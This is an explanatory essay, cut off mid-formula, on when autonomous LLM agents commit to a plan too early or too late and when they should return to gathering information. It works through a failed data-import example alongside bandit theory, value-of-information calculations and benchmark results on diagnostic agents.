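# Premature commitment in autonomous agents, and when to return to gathering information

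## What it means for an agent to commit to a plan

An autonomous agent is a system that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. In most tasks, it must divide its effort between gathering information and executing. Gathering information, which researchers call exploration, means acting in order to learn, even when that sets the agent back in the short term. Executing, or exploitation, means acting on what it already believes in order to finish the task or collect the reward. An agent that switches to execution too early may follow a poor plan to the end, while one that switches too late wastes time and money, and the delay sometimes causes harm.

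Suppose a company loads a supplier's sales records into its database every night. One morning the import has failed, and an agent has to repair it. It opens two logs and finds errors from the parser, the code that turns the supplier's file into database rows. It concludes that the supplier has changed the file format and rewrites the parser. Thirty actions later it runs the import, which fails again. This time the agent finds a log line that points to an expired credential, so the supplier's server no longer accepts the company's login.

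An agent commits when it settles on one plan or interpretation, so that its later actions serve that choice and no longer test it. In the example, this happened somewhere between the second log and the rewrite. A committed agent may open ten more logs, but it does so to find out which columns moved, not to check whether the format theory is right. Re-entry means leaving execution to gather information again. Reconsideration is broader and means deliberating again about an adopted plan, with or without new facts. A trigger is an observable condition that sets off either one, and the credential line should be one. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) reports that Riddell and colleagues analysed 48,000 simulated diagnostic runs and found that agents rarely drop an early theory, even when later tool outputs contradict it.

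Researchers do not agree on what makes a commitment premature. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a catalogue of reasoning failures in cloud diagnosis, has annotators mark a commitment as premature when a model had the opportunity to explore, offered fewer than two reasonable alternatives and went straight to a definitive cause. This rule is easy to apply, but it considers only behaviour, so it could flag an agent that had little need for a second theory because its first log contained the words "credential expired". Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, reserve the term for early settling that prevents useful revision. That definition is better, and it can be made exact by calling a commitment premature when the value of further information would have outweighed the time and resources needed to get it.

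### How the agent works

Most current agents of this kind are LLM agents, in which a large language model runs in a loop: it reasons, calls a tool or acts, and reads the result. The pattern goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao et al., 2022). In the paper's notation, an agent at time *t* receives an observation *o*ₜ and picks an action *a*ₜ according to a policy π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ), where the context *c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ) contains all observations and actions so far. *ReAct* added thoughts, which are pieces of text the model produces that change nothing in the outside world but join the context and so feed into every later choice.

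Once the agent has written "the file format changed", that sentence is part of the input to every later step. But the credential line enters the context too, and *SemaClaw* (2026) describes this as the loop's mechanism for self-correction, because an observation that contradicts the agent's expectation can redirect its next thought without anyone stepping in. The loop allows the agent to return to gathering information but doesn't guarantee that it will. Yao and colleagues already saw runs get stuck. When they labelled a sample of failures on a question-answering test by hand, 47% were reasoning errors, a category that includes repeating the same steps without finding a way out.

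An interaction budget, the number of actions or queries an agent may use on a task, limits how long the loop can run. Mehta and Datta stop their agents after 25 steps, where each step consists of a thought, an action and an observation. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) allows 100 steps just to explore an unfamiliar environment before the agent receives a task. An agent with a budget of 20 calls that uses 15 to read logs has five left for the repair.

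The agent also sees only part of the world, a condition called partial observability. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents under this condition on 754 faults in two demonstration cloud applications. The agent gets a user's complaint, a set of diagnostic tools and a list of permitted answers. Everything else about the system stays hidden until the agent queries it, and each query returns one piece of information.

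The agent has to act on beliefs it holds with some degree of confidence. After reading two logs, it might reasonably put 80% on a changed format and 20% on a credential problem (these figures are invented and ignore other causes). Suppose it then reads a line about a refused login, which is twenty times as likely if the credential has expired as if only the format changed. The odds move from 4 to 1 in favour of the format to 5 to 1 in favour of the credential, or about 83%. Language models do not usually track these probabilities explicitly, so an observer has to infer their confidence from what they do. An agent that keeps adjusting column names after reading the line is behaving as if a format change were still 80% likely.

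The simplest formal version of the problem is the bandit problem, named after slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown average payouts and learns about a machine only by playing it. The gambler may lose money by trying an uncertain machine, but learns nothing about the others while playing the current favourite. Theorists score a strategy by its regret, the reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), LLM agents faced a choice of this sort in runs of 50 rounds, deciding which of two fellow agents to delegate work to. They tended to fix on one partner within the first few rounds, and in many runs it was the worse one. A repair job differs from a bandit problem because an agent can gather information, such as by reading a log, without repairing anything, but it involves the same tradeoff between learning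 more and acting on what the agent already knows.

### Three situations that look alike

An outside observer would see the import agent read two logs, rewrite a parser and then hit a credential error. At least three different histories would fit what the observer saw.

The agent may never have had enough information. The credential had expired before the first failure, so the server sent an error page instead of the file, and the parser failed on that page. Neither log included the server's response, but one more query would have revealed the cause.

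An agent may also have enough information when it commits to a plan, only for the world to change afterwards. Suppose the supplier had changed the format and a new parser was the right repair, but the credential expired while the agent was writing it. More reading beforehand would not have revealed the expiry, so the agent needed a way to notice the change.

Alternatively, the agent misread a log it already had. The second log contained a refusal code from the server, which the agent mistook for a side effect of the broken file. Reading more logs might not have helped, because the agent had already opened the decisive one.

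Agents in many recorded runs misread the evidence they collected. Wang and colleagues attach to each fault a graph of the facts needed to justify the right answer, so they can tell when an agent collected all of them and still got it wrong. On one of the two applications, Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model, did this in 21.7% of cases, and GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, did so in 3.9%. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) categorized failed diagnoses from a single agent framework running on two models, with 500 cases for each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 50 times and Qwen3.5-Plus 104 times. In 34% of Sonnet's failures and 63.5% of Qwen's, the agent never ran a query that would have exposed a decisive resource signal. The agent misinterpreted telemetry in 86% of Sonnet's failures and 61.5% of Qwen's, but because Sonnet failed less often, that is about 43 runs against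 64. The categories overlap, so a single run can both omit a query and misinterpret telemetry.

Neither study offers much evidence about environments that change during the task. Wang and colleagues replay a frozen snapshot of each incident, which makes comparisons fair but means that no credential can expire halfway through.

### Noise, or a different situation

The credential line is hard to act on partly because logs are full of errors that mean nothing. Suppose the import fails about one night in twenty because of network timeouts, and the standard fix is to run it again. A single timeout is then noise within a known situation. *Contextual uncertainty* is doubt about which situation the agent is in, such as whether it is in the ordinary one, where retrying works, or one where the login is no longer valid and retrying will never work.

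Noise and a change in the underlying situation call for opposite responses. Pulcu and Browning (2025), in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, illustrate this with a slow drive to work. A driver delayed by a broken-down lorry should keep to the usual route the next day, but one delayed by new roadworks should find another, even though the delay may be identical. When outcomes are noisy, each one carries little information, as *A nonlinear relationship between prediction errors and learning rates in human reinforcement-learning* explains, so a learner should average over many of them. When the underlying situation has changed, the learner should give recent outcomes more weight.

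People are not especially good at telling noise from real change. Pulcu and Browning had 70 participants choose repeatedly between two shapes whose wins and losses varied, and changed the amount of noise and the rate of real change independently. Both could produce a similar range of outcomes, so participants could tell them apart only by the order of outcomes over time. Participants correctly learned faster when real change was more rapid, but they did not consistently learn more slowly when noise was higher. An ideal statistical learner adjusted correctly to both, and behaved like the participants only when the researchers made its estimates of noise and change less precise. People probably do track noise, but imprecisely, and mistake some of it for change. An agent with this weakness would abandon a good plan after a chance timeout.

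### A bad outcome does not prove a bad decision

Whether the import agent committed too early depends on what another observation was worth at the time, which decision theorists call the value of information, and not on whether the credential turned out to be the problem. Suppose that checking the credential takes one call and shows whether it is at fault, while a needless rewrite wastes thirty. At a 20% chance that the credential is at fault, the check saves six calls on average, so skipping it was a mistake. At a 1% chance, the check saves only 0.3 calls on average, which is less than the one call it takes, so skipping it was a good decision even if the credential later proved to be the cause.

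Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, wrote that information that becomes available only after a decision is irrelevant to the decision's quality. They also showed that this principle is hard to follow. In their first experiment, 20 students were given the relevant odds and rated medical decisions from −3 to 3. A physician's decision to perform a heart operation that kills 8% of patients received an average rating of 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Poker players disparage the habit of judging decisions by their outcomes as "resulting", according to the National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026).

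Outcomes are still evidence in some circumstances. Baron and Hershey allow that a judge who does not know what the decision-maker knew may learn something about it from the result, and that results can correct probability estimates across a series of similar decisions. The first use matters less with LLM agents, because the transcript records what the agent had read. The second matters a great deal, because a thousand outcomes can show whether an agent skips checks worth making, even though one failed import shows very little about its habits.

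A correct diagnosis can be similarly misleading, because an agent may reach it without enough evidence. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5 did this in 33.1% of cases on one application and 29.4% on the other. In one run from their benchmark, an agent correctly blamed a delay in the code of a product catalogue after seeing response times climb from about 2 milliseconds to 4,000. It never opened the code, which contained an obvious three-second pause. The researchers also audited 100 correct but incompletely supported runs from three models. In 73% of them, the agent had stopped at a telling error message without tracing its source, and another 22% amounted to guesses from ambiguous evidence.

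However, I don't think committing on incomplete evidence is always premature. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that error messages of this kind often correlate strongly with the fault, and when the correlation is strong enough, checking further adds little information. They set a stricter standard because an engineer who is about to change a live system should see the faulty setting first.

### The opposite error

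An agent can also have enough information to act but keep gathering more. In *JET*, Choi, Han and Lee (2026) studied agents that answer questions about large bodies of code. They forced an answer after every step and scored each one. In one run, the answer forced after the third tool call scored higher than the final answer the agent gave 26 calls later. They define the point of sufficient information as the earliest step with the highest average score, and count every later tool call as over-exploration. Each additional call wastes more computation than the last, because the model reprocesses its whole growing context at each step.

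Their measure also has a hindsight problem, because it scores answers against a reference that the agent never sees. An agent at step three may have had good reason to doubt an answer that happened to be right. The average score levelling off while agents keep exploring is stronger evidence than any single run.

Gathering more information than necessary can also make the result worse. *Sophrosyne* (2026) counted how often database agents inspected the structure of tables and compared this with the number of tables the correct query used. Agents exceeded that number by up to 65%, and the extra inspections led to errors in the queries they wrote. Setting the models to reason harder made almost no difference to the number of inspections. Large models have this habit too, though not all to the same degree. In *Explore or Confirm?* (2026), three of five models spent too many measurements re-testing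 candidates they had already measured, while GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not.

People also seem to approve of needless checks. In some of Baron and Hershey's cases, a physician ordered a test so inaccurate that treating the patient was the best choice whatever the result. Students gave the decision to order it an average rating above 1, on the "correct" side of the scale.

The length of a run does not show which error the agent made. On one of the applications Wang and colleagues used, GPT-5 averaged under six steps and gathered complete evidence in 39% of cases. The much smaller Qwen3-8B averaged nearly sixteen steps, many of them repeats, and gathered complete evidence in 19%. Lu and colleagues found that, within the same framework, wrong diagnoses took up to 11 more rounds than right ones. An agent can make both errors in one run if it commits to the file format at its second log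 and then makes forty calls to confirm it.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Researchers can use theory to calculate the best time to stop gathering information if they know the probabilities and losses involved. Nobody has those numbers for a real import job, so theory is mostly useful there for working out which quantities matter. In a simulation, researchers can set those quantities themselves. *Introducing The Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulated robot in a changing, unpredictable world. Both the robot and the world are adjustable, so researchers can test which reasoning strategies succeed in which environments. Results from such a world may not carry over to a cloud server.

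Controlled experiments give real agents the same facts and vary one thing at a time, which is the way to find causes. Recorded runs are closer to ordinary work and show what an agent had read before it acted, but not what it would have done after reading one more log. Measurements of a model's internal states have a similar limit. Mehta and Datta can detect that repeated runs have settled into stable behaviour, but not whether they settled too soon. Trials of remedies test whether a change in training or in the loop improves results, and they need to measure the right result. When Mehta and Datta told a model to commit to a strategy, its runs varied 28% less than with a filler prompt of equal length, but its answers were no more accurate.

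## Theory: how much information to gather before committing

Suppose an agent chooses between two options in each of *n* rounds. Each choice returns a reward drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1, and the two options' average rewards differ by *D*. The agent does not know which option is better. It could try each one *m* times, pick whichever had the higher average, and stay with it for the remaining *n* − 2*m* rounds. Statisticians call this explore-then-commit. A company does this when it shows visitors two versions of a website for a week and then keeps the one that earned more.

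### A fixed number of trials

During the trials, the agent uses the inferior option *m* times and earns *D* less each time than it would with the better option, so it is certain to lose *mD* in reward. After committing, it loses *D* in every remaining round, but only if it picked the wrong option.

To find the chance of a wrong pick, pair up the trials and subtract the inferior option's reward from the better option's in each pair. Each difference has mean *D* and variance 2. The sum of *m* differences has mean *mD* and standard deviation √(2*m*), and the agent picks wrongly when that sum is negative. For this to happen, the sum must land *mD*/√(2*m*) = *D*√(*m*/2) standard deviations below its mean. The probability is Φ(−*D*√(*m*/2)), where Φ is the normal distribution function. Adding the two losses gives the expected regret, which Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016), in *On Explore-Then-Commit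 Strategies*, derive in the same way:

regret = *mD* + (*n* − 2*m*) *D* Φ(−*D*√(*m*/2))

With a gap of 0.2 and 10,000 rounds, the formula gives these values:

| Trials of each option (*m*) | Cost of the trials | Chance of a wrong pick | Expected cost of a wrong pick | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 24% | 477 | 482 |
| 100 | 20 | 7.9% | 154 | 174 |
| 300 | 60 | 0.7% | 13 | 73 |
| 400 | 80 | 0.2% | 4 | 84 |

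At *m* = 25, one more trial of each option adds 0.2 to regret but takes about 8.7 off the expected regret from a wrong pick, so stopping there is clearly premature. At *m* = 400, another pair of trials still adds 0.2 but takes off only about 0.05. The two effects balance near *m* = 280, where total regret is about 73 and the agent has used under 6% of its rounds on trials. In this example, stopping 180 trials per option too early adds about 100 to total regret, while stopping 180 too late adds about 21.

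The best number of trials of each option, *m*, depends heavily on the gap *D* between the two options' averages. Garivier and colleagues put it at about 2*W*(*n*²*D*⁴/32π)/*D*², where *n* is the number of rounds and *W*(*y*) is the number *w* that solves *we*ʷ = *y*. Over 10,000 rounds, the best *m* is roughly 680 for a gap of 0.1, 280 for 0.2 and 70 for 0.5. An agent that plans for a gap of 0.5 and meets one of 0.2 has a regret of about 244 instead of 73. If it plans for 0.2 and meets 0.5, its regret is about 142 instead of 43. The agent doesn't know the gap in advance, because it is running the trials to learn about the two averages. Garivier and colleagues conclude that no fixed number of trials is reasonable when the gap is unknown.

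### How a greedy agent gets stuck

A greedy agent skips the planned trials. It might try each option once and then always use the one with the best average so far. It updates its averages after every round, so it seems able to correct an early mistake.

An agent that always chooses the option with the best average so far often can't recover from an unlucky start. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) gives the classic example, in which every reward is 0 or 1. If the better option returns 0 on its first trial and the worse one returns 1, the agent never tries the better option again, because the worse option's average includes that one success and so always stays above 0. With options that pay off 60% and 50% of the time, this happens in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of runs. More starting data does not remove the problem. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi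 and colleagues, 2023) proves that greedy choice fails much more generally, with a probability that scales with the gap between the options.

Slivkins and colleagues found the exact condition under which a greedy agent can get stuck when it considers a finite set of possible reward patterns. Suppose option A has an average reward of 0.5 and option B has 0.7, but the agent believes that B's average is 0.3. Its belief about A is correct, so it can keep choosing A for ever without seeing anything that contradicts its beliefs. They call such a false reward pattern a decoy. If a decoy exists, the agent has some chance (possibly a very small one) of staying on the wrong option for ever. If none exists, its regret grows only with the logarithm of time. An agent that knew in advance that the two averages add up to 1.2 would have no decoy here, because learning that A's average is 0.5 would reveal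 that B's is 0.7.

In the import example, an agent that looks only at parser errors can mistake an expired login for a file-format problem, because both produce those errors.

*Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) analyzes a seller that reasons correctly from everything it sees but can still settle permanently on the wrong price. The seller knows that the chance of a sale at price *p* is either 1.4 − 0.9*p* or 0.8 − 0.3*p*. The best price is 0.78 under the first formula and 1.33 under the second. At a price of 1, both formulas give a 50% chance of a sale, so the seller learns nothing about which one is true. A greedy seller, which always charges the price with the highest expected revenue under its current beliefs, charges exactly 1 when it gives the second formula a 67% probability. If it starts from even odds, that probability always drifts to 67% and stays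 there when the second formula is true, and does so half the time when the first is true.

A small amount of deliberate experimentation fixes this. Harrison and colleagues had the seller switch to a test price whenever its belief came close to the uninformative value. With well-chosen settings, the seller's losses over 2,000 sales periods were about equal to the ideal profit from four periods. With a test price of 1, which gave the seller no information, the losses exceeded the ideal profit from 100 periods.

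Agents that aren't greedy can also fail to learn the truth, however long they operate. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) studied a seller who follows the best possible policy, which includes experimenting, but values future profit less than present profit. Harrison and colleagues explain that even this seller may never learn the true demand. Discounting future profit limits the value of learning the demand, so after enough bad luck another experiment costs more than it can return. The seller may then keep charging the wrong price forever, but this is not premature commitment in the sense used here.

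Exploring for one's own short-term benefit doesn't prevent premature commitment either. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) models a line of agents who each make several decisions and pass on everything they observed. Each agent plans optimally for its own episode, so it will experiment early on if that helps its later choices. For any fixed episode length, the group still abandons the better option with positive probability, and its total regret grows in proportion to time. The motivating case is people who use an AI system in short bursts and share what worked.

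### Keeping the commitment provisional

An agent can avoid getting stuck by scoring options higher when it knows little about them. Upper-confidence-bound methods score each option on its average plus a bonus for uncertainty, then use the option with the highest score. In a version that Garivier and colleagues analyse, the bonus for an option used *N* times is √((2/*N*) log(*n*/*N*)), where log is the natural logarithm.

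Suppose that in a run of 10,000 rounds, option A has averaged 0.5 over 1,000 uses and option B has averaged 0.3 over 100. A's bonus is 0.07 and B's is 0.30, so B has the higher score (average plus bonus), about 0.60 to 0.57, and the agent switches back to B. If B keeps averaging 0.3, its score drops below A's after 23 more uses and the agent returns to A. A's bonus also shrinks with use, so the agent will try B again if enough rounds remain, and it never permanently rules out either option.

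Thompson sampling gets a similar result by randomizing. The agent keeps a probability distribution over each option's average reward, draws one value from each distribution, and uses the option with the highest draw. With the same data and no prior preference, it would choose B about once in 35 rounds, and less often as evidence against B builds up.

Some of this exploration is unavoidable. In 1985, Lai and Robbins proved a lower bound on the regret of any strategy that does reasonably well on every version of the problem. As Zhang and Ying (2023), in *Fast and Regret Optimal Best Arm Identification*, state it, regret divided by log *n* cannot in the long run fall below

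Σ Δₐ / KL(νₐ, ν\*)

The sum runs over the inferior options. Δₐ is the gap between option *a* and the best one, and KL(νₐ, ν\*) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their reward distributions, which measures the average evidence one trial gives for telling them apart. For two normal distributions with variance 1, the divergence is *D*²/2, so the bound is 2 log *n* / *D*. The bound arises because the seemingly inferior option might be the best one, and an agent needs about log *n* units of evidence to rule that out. Upper-confidence-bound methods can match the bound, and *Thompson Sampling* (2012) proves that Thompson sampling matches it for rewards of 0 or 1.

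In the running example the bound comes to about 92, yet explore-then-commit had a regret of 73. These figures are consistent because the agent used its knowledge of the gap to choose *m*, and because the bound describes only what happens as *n* grows without limit. Real horizons can be far from that limit. Balsubramani (2026), in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*, ran algorithms that are optimal in the long run on published data such as movie ratings, and their regret stayed below the bound at every horizon tested. An agent designer should therefore use the bound as a guide to what drives the regret from learning, and be wary of using it to decide how much regret to allow for.

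### Stopping when the evidence suffices

An agent that fixes *m* in advance keeps sampling even if the first 50 trials are lopsided, and stops on schedule even if the result is a near tie. In Abraham Wald's sequential test, from the 1940s, the stopping point depends on the results. After each pair of trials, the agent updates the log of the odds between "the first option is better by *D*" and "the second option is better by *D*". It stops as soon as the log odds pass a threshold in either direction.

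With a gap of 0.2 and a 1% tolerance for error, a fixed design needs about 270 trials of each option, and Wald's test needs about 115 on average. As the tolerance shrinks, the ratio between the two approaches four. Wald's test saves trials by stopping early when one option pulls ahead quickly.

Garivier and colleagues use this test in explore-then-commit. Their threshold is log(*nD*²). In the running example, the agent commits once one option's total reward is 30 ahead of the other's. The lead grows by 0.2 per pair on average, so this takes about 150 pairs. The chance of picking the wrong option is about 1 in 400. Regret is roughly 35, about half of what it is with the best fixed number of trials.

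The test still relies on a known gap. When the gap is unknown, researchers call the problem best-arm identification. *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (2016) describes a strategy as a sampling rule for choosing what to try next, a stopping rule for ending the trials as soon as the evidence suffices, and a decision rule for naming the winner. For two normal options with a gap of *D*, the best strategy needs about (8/*D*²) log(1/δ) trials in total to keep the chance of error below δ. With a gap of 0.2 and a 1% error rate, that is about 920 trials (460 of each option), four times as many as Wald's test needs when the gap is known.

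Best-arm identification counts trials and ignores the reward lost during them, known as regret. That makes it a better model than the ordinary bandit problem for an agent that is only reading logs. Limiting trials and limiting regret conflict somewhat. According to *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments* (2024), minimizing regret makes an experiment's relative length grow without limit. But a variant of Thompson sampling that uses a fair coin flip to choose between its top option and a challenger keeps both regret and length within twice their minimums, so an agent loses fairly little by trying to limit both.

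### What separating the two phases costs

Garivier and colleagues asked how much an agent loses by having separate phases at all, even if it stops exploring at the ideal moment. For two normal options, long-run regret is a constant times log *n* / *D*, and they proved the best possible constant for each kind of strategy:

| Strategy | Gap unknown | Gap known |
|---|---|---|
| Free to switch at any time | 2 | 1/2 |
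| Two phases, stopping on the evidence | 4 | 1 |
| Two phases, fixed number of trials | none works | 4 |

A strict two-phase agent loses twice as much as one that may always switch back. When the gap between the options' averages is unknown, this is because an agent free to switch mostly uses the option it favours, and so learns that option's average almost exactly and remains uncertain only about the other. A two-phase agent that alternates between the options has to compare two equally uncertain averages, and it must finish the comparison before it commits because it cannot switch afterwards.

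An agent can commit for good without this loss. Zhang and Ying designed a strategy that explores with upper confidence bounds, so that most trials go to the favourite, and then commits permanently. It reaches the optimal constant of 2. When the agent knows a lower limit on the gap, it commits after a number of rounds proportional to log *n*. A variant that doesn't need this limit commits once one option has had somewhat more than log *n* times as many trials as any other, which takes on the order of (log *n*)² rounds. In their simulations, the strategy that commits had over 20% less regret than a standard upper-confidence-bound method that kept exploring to the end. The strategy in *Double Explore-then-Commit* (2020) explores and commits twice, and Zhang and Ying list it as also reaching the constant of 2, so a single planned return to gathering information is enough to recover what the strict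 design loses.

These are long-run results, but most agents run for only a few steps (Mehta and Datta's had 25). In the simulations by Garivier and colleagues, which used a gap of 0.2, the two-phase strategy for unknown gaps did very well on short horizons. Other strategies overtook it only when *nD*² was much larger than 10, which at this gap means well over 250 rounds.

Acting greedily can be sensible when the horizon is short. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2026) splits a greedy agent's regret into the regret from sampling options before it drops them and the regret from settling on the wrong one. More sampling makes settling on the wrong option rarer, but at some point it adds more regret than it prevents. The paper proposes scoring each option as (*S* + α)/(*N* + β), where *S* is its number of successes in *N* trials, and α and β act as imaginary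 successes and trials.

With α = β = 2, the agent in the 0-or-1 example does not get stuck. The better option scores 2/3 after its unlucky first trial, and the worse option scores 1 after its lucky one. The worse option yields a 1 only half the time, so its score eventually falls below 2/3 and the agent returns to the better option. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, tuned versions of this rule matched or beat Thompson sampling and other leading methods. An agent with few rounds left may do better to accept a small risk of getting stuck than to spend rounds guarding against it.

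### What one more check is worth

An agent that can inspect a system before acting on it should spend effort on a check only if the result is likely enough to change what it does next.

Suppose plan A yields 10 if some assumption holds and 0 if it doesn't, while plan B always yields 6. The agent believes the assumption with probability *p*. Without more information, it expects the larger of 10*p* and 6. With a perfect check, it would choose A when the assumption holds and B when it doesn't, for an average of 10*p* + 6(1 − *p*). The value of the check is the difference between these two amounts. When *p* is 60% or more, the agent would choose A without the check, so the check is worth 6(1 − *p*), because it gains the agent 6 whenever the assumption fails. That is 0.3 at 95% confidence and 1.8 at 70%. Below 60%, the agent would choose B without the check, so the check is worth 4*p*, because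 it gains the agent 4 whenever the assumption holds. The value peaks at 2.4 when *p* is 60% and the two plans are equally good.

If making the check lowers the payoff by 1, it's worth making when *p* is between 25% and about 83%. An agent that starts at 95% should therefore go ahead with plan A without checking. Suppose it then sees an error that is eight times as likely if the assumption is false. Its odds fall from 19 to 1 to about 2.4 to 1, or roughly 70%. The expected benefit of the check is now nearly twice the payoff it uses up, so the agent should make it, even though it was right to skip it earlier. Evidence only 3.8 times as likely if the assumption is false would have been enough to justify the check. Evidence more than 57 times as likely would push *p* below 25%, and the agent should then switch to plan B without checking.

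An agent should therefore base the choice to reopen a decision on its confidence and the stakes as well as on the error. An agent that decides against the check once and never recalculates will not notice when the check becomes worthwhile.

Real checks are sometimes wrong, which lowers their value. If the agent is 70% confident in plan A, a check that is right 80% of the time is worth 0.88, which no longer covers its cost of 1. At 95% confidence the same check is worth nothing, because even after a bad result the agent would be about 83% confident in plan A and would still choose it. Students in Baron and Hershey's study approved of medical tests that were useless because no result would have changed the decision.

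Judging checks one at a time can miss their combined value, though. Two independent bad results would lower the agent's confidence from 95% to 54% and make it switch, so a pair of checks has some value even though each one alone has none. The value here is only about 0.04, but it would be larger if more were at stake.

### Irreversible actions and sunk cost

In the standard bandit problem, a bad choice affects only one round's reward, and the agent can choose differently in the next. Many real actions are harder to undo. An import agent can test its new parser on a copy of the database and discard the copy, but if it overwrites the live tables with misread rows, it may not be able to recover the old data.

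In the same example, with the agent still 95% confident in plan A, the value of a perfect check depends on what happens if the assumption is false. If the agent can notice the failure and switch to plan B with a loss of 1, the check is worth just 0.05, because trying the plan also tests it and little is lost if it fails. If failure leaves the agent with nothing, the check is worth 0.3, as before. If failure also destroys something worth 20, the check is worth 1.3, and the agent should now run it even if doing so reduces its payoff by 1. A single confidence threshold for every action will therefore be too strict for harmless steps or too lax for destructive ones.

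Reversibility also affects the order in which an agent should work. The agent benefits from delaying steps it can't undo, as long as waiting does little harm, because what it learns in the meantime can still change its decision about them.

Effort already spent should not count in favour of a plan, since the agent can't recover it either way. But this principle is easy to misapply, because past effort also reduces the effort that remains. Suppose that success is worth 10, that plan A takes 30 actions which each subtract 0.1, and that plan B is worth 6 overall. If *p* is the probability that A succeeds, A is worth 10*p* − 3 at the start and beats B only if *p* is above 90%. After 20 actions, the remaining 10 subtract only 1, so A is worth 10*p* − 1 and beats B if *p* is above 70%. If the agent's confidence in A has fallen to 75% by then, it should still finish A, even though 75% would have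 been too low to justify starting it.

An agent making the sunk-cost error would also credit plan A with the 2 already spent, and would continue until its confidence fell to 50%. Between 50% and 70%, it would be continuing only because of what it had already done. An observer who sees an agent persist with a doubtful plan needs to know how much work was left to tell whether the agent is reasoning well or making this error.

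### When the assumptions fail

These calculations all take the payoffs as given, but some errors in the payoffs matter little. If plan B is worth 5 instead of 6, a check that reduces the payoff by 1 is still wasteful at 95% confidence and worthwhile at 70%. However, mistaking a failure that loses 20 for one that loses nothing reverses the decision about whether to check. An agent that can estimate only one number well should probably estimate the loss from being wrong.

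The formulas also require calibrated beliefs, so that what the agent believes with 95% confidence is true 95% of the time. If it is true only 70% of the time, the agent values the check at 0.3 and skips it when it is actually worth 1.8, losing a net 0.8 on average each time. An underconfident agent makes the opposite mistake and spends 1 on checks worth 0.3. An agent that never thought of the expired credential is worse off, because it treats the file-format theory as certain, and at 100% confidence every check appears worthless.

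Ordinary calibration may not be enough on a long run. *Bandit Social Learning*, by Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, proves that agents who stay within confidence intervals of a fixed width, such as 95% intervals, get stuck on the worse option with a probability that does not fall as the run gets longer. A confidence level that is adequate for one decision is too low for an agent that relies on it thousands of times. Upper-confidence-bound methods avoid this by using a higher confidence level as the number of rounds grows. The paper also shows that regret falls sharply if even a small fraction of decisions are optimistic about uncertain options.

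Finally, the average rewards in these models never change, so evidence never goes out of date. This lets an agent try a rejected option less and less often, and lets explore-then-commit stop trying it altogether. If rewards can change, the rejected option may become the better one while the agent isn't trying it.

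## Theory: when a changing world calls for new information

In a non-stationary environment, where rewards or rules change over time, an agent's evidence can go out of date. The agent can notice if the option it is using gets worse, because its rewards fall, but nothing it observes changes if an option it has rejected gets better. Similarly, an import agent that last logged in to the supplier's server this morning won't notice if the login stops working while it rewrites the parser, because nothing it reads during that work depends on the login.

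The agent's belief in the login may then be stale, meaning it once had good support but later events have made it false. The agent can find this out only by gathering information its current plan doesn't call for.

### What a settled agent can miss

Most of the theory concerns piecewise-stationary problems, in which average rewards stay fixed for a while and then jump at times the agent doesn't know. In these problems, theorists measure regret against whichever option is best in each round.

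Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, work out how much a settled agent can lose. They divide a run into equal blocks and let a rejected option become the best one during a single block. The agent has to try that option several times within the block to notice the change. If the option improves by half a standard deviation, each trial gives 0.125 units of evidence on average (again measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence), so eight trials give only one unit, too little to distinguish the improvement from luck. An agent that tries the option 100 times in 10,000 rounds needs about 800 rounds to make eight trials, so it can miss an improvement that lasts that long.

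Their theorem shows a tradeoff between an agent's regret when one such change occurs and its regret when nothing changes. Under mild conditions, the product of the two is at least a constant times the number of rounds *T*. Standard upper-confidence-bound methods have regret of order log *T* when nothing changes, so they must have regret of order *T*/log *T* in some problems with a change. No method can keep both regrets below the order of √*T*. For 10,000 rounds, log *T* is about 9 and √*T* is 100, so protecting against a change adds considerable regret even if the change never comes.

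Stale averages can also keep an agent on an option that has become worse. In one of Garivier and Moulines's simulations, one option always gave a reward 50% of the time. Another gave a reward 40% of the time, rose to 90% at round 3,000 and fell back to 40% at round 5,000. A standard upper-confidence-bound agent found the improvement quickly because it had rarely tried that option, so the option's uncertainty bonus was still large. After round 5,000, the agent took a very long time to switch back. An average built from 2,000 rounds at 90% takes about 8,000 rounds at 40% to fall to 50%.

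### Forgetting old data

Passive methods give old data less weight without testing whether a change has happened, so any stale belief eventually fades. Garivier and Moulines analyse two such methods, both built on upper confidence bounds.

The discounted version multiplies the weight of every past reward by a factor γ, slightly below 1, in each round. With γ = 0.9975, the value used for 10,000 rounds, a reward from 400 rounds ago counts for 37% as much as a new one. The agent computes each option's average and uncertainty bonus from these weighted counts. If it ignores an option for 400 rounds, that option's effective count shrinks by the same proportion and its bonus grows by about 65%. After 1,600 rounds the bonus is more than seven times as large, and the agent soon tries the option again without needing a separate rule for renewed exploration.

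The sliding-window version uses only the last τ rounds and ignores everything earlier. A short window makes the agent relearn the inferior options often, roughly once per window. With a long window, up to τ rounds after each change are spoiled by data from before it. The number of rounds spent on an inferior option is at most about

*C* (*T*/τ) log τ + τϒ

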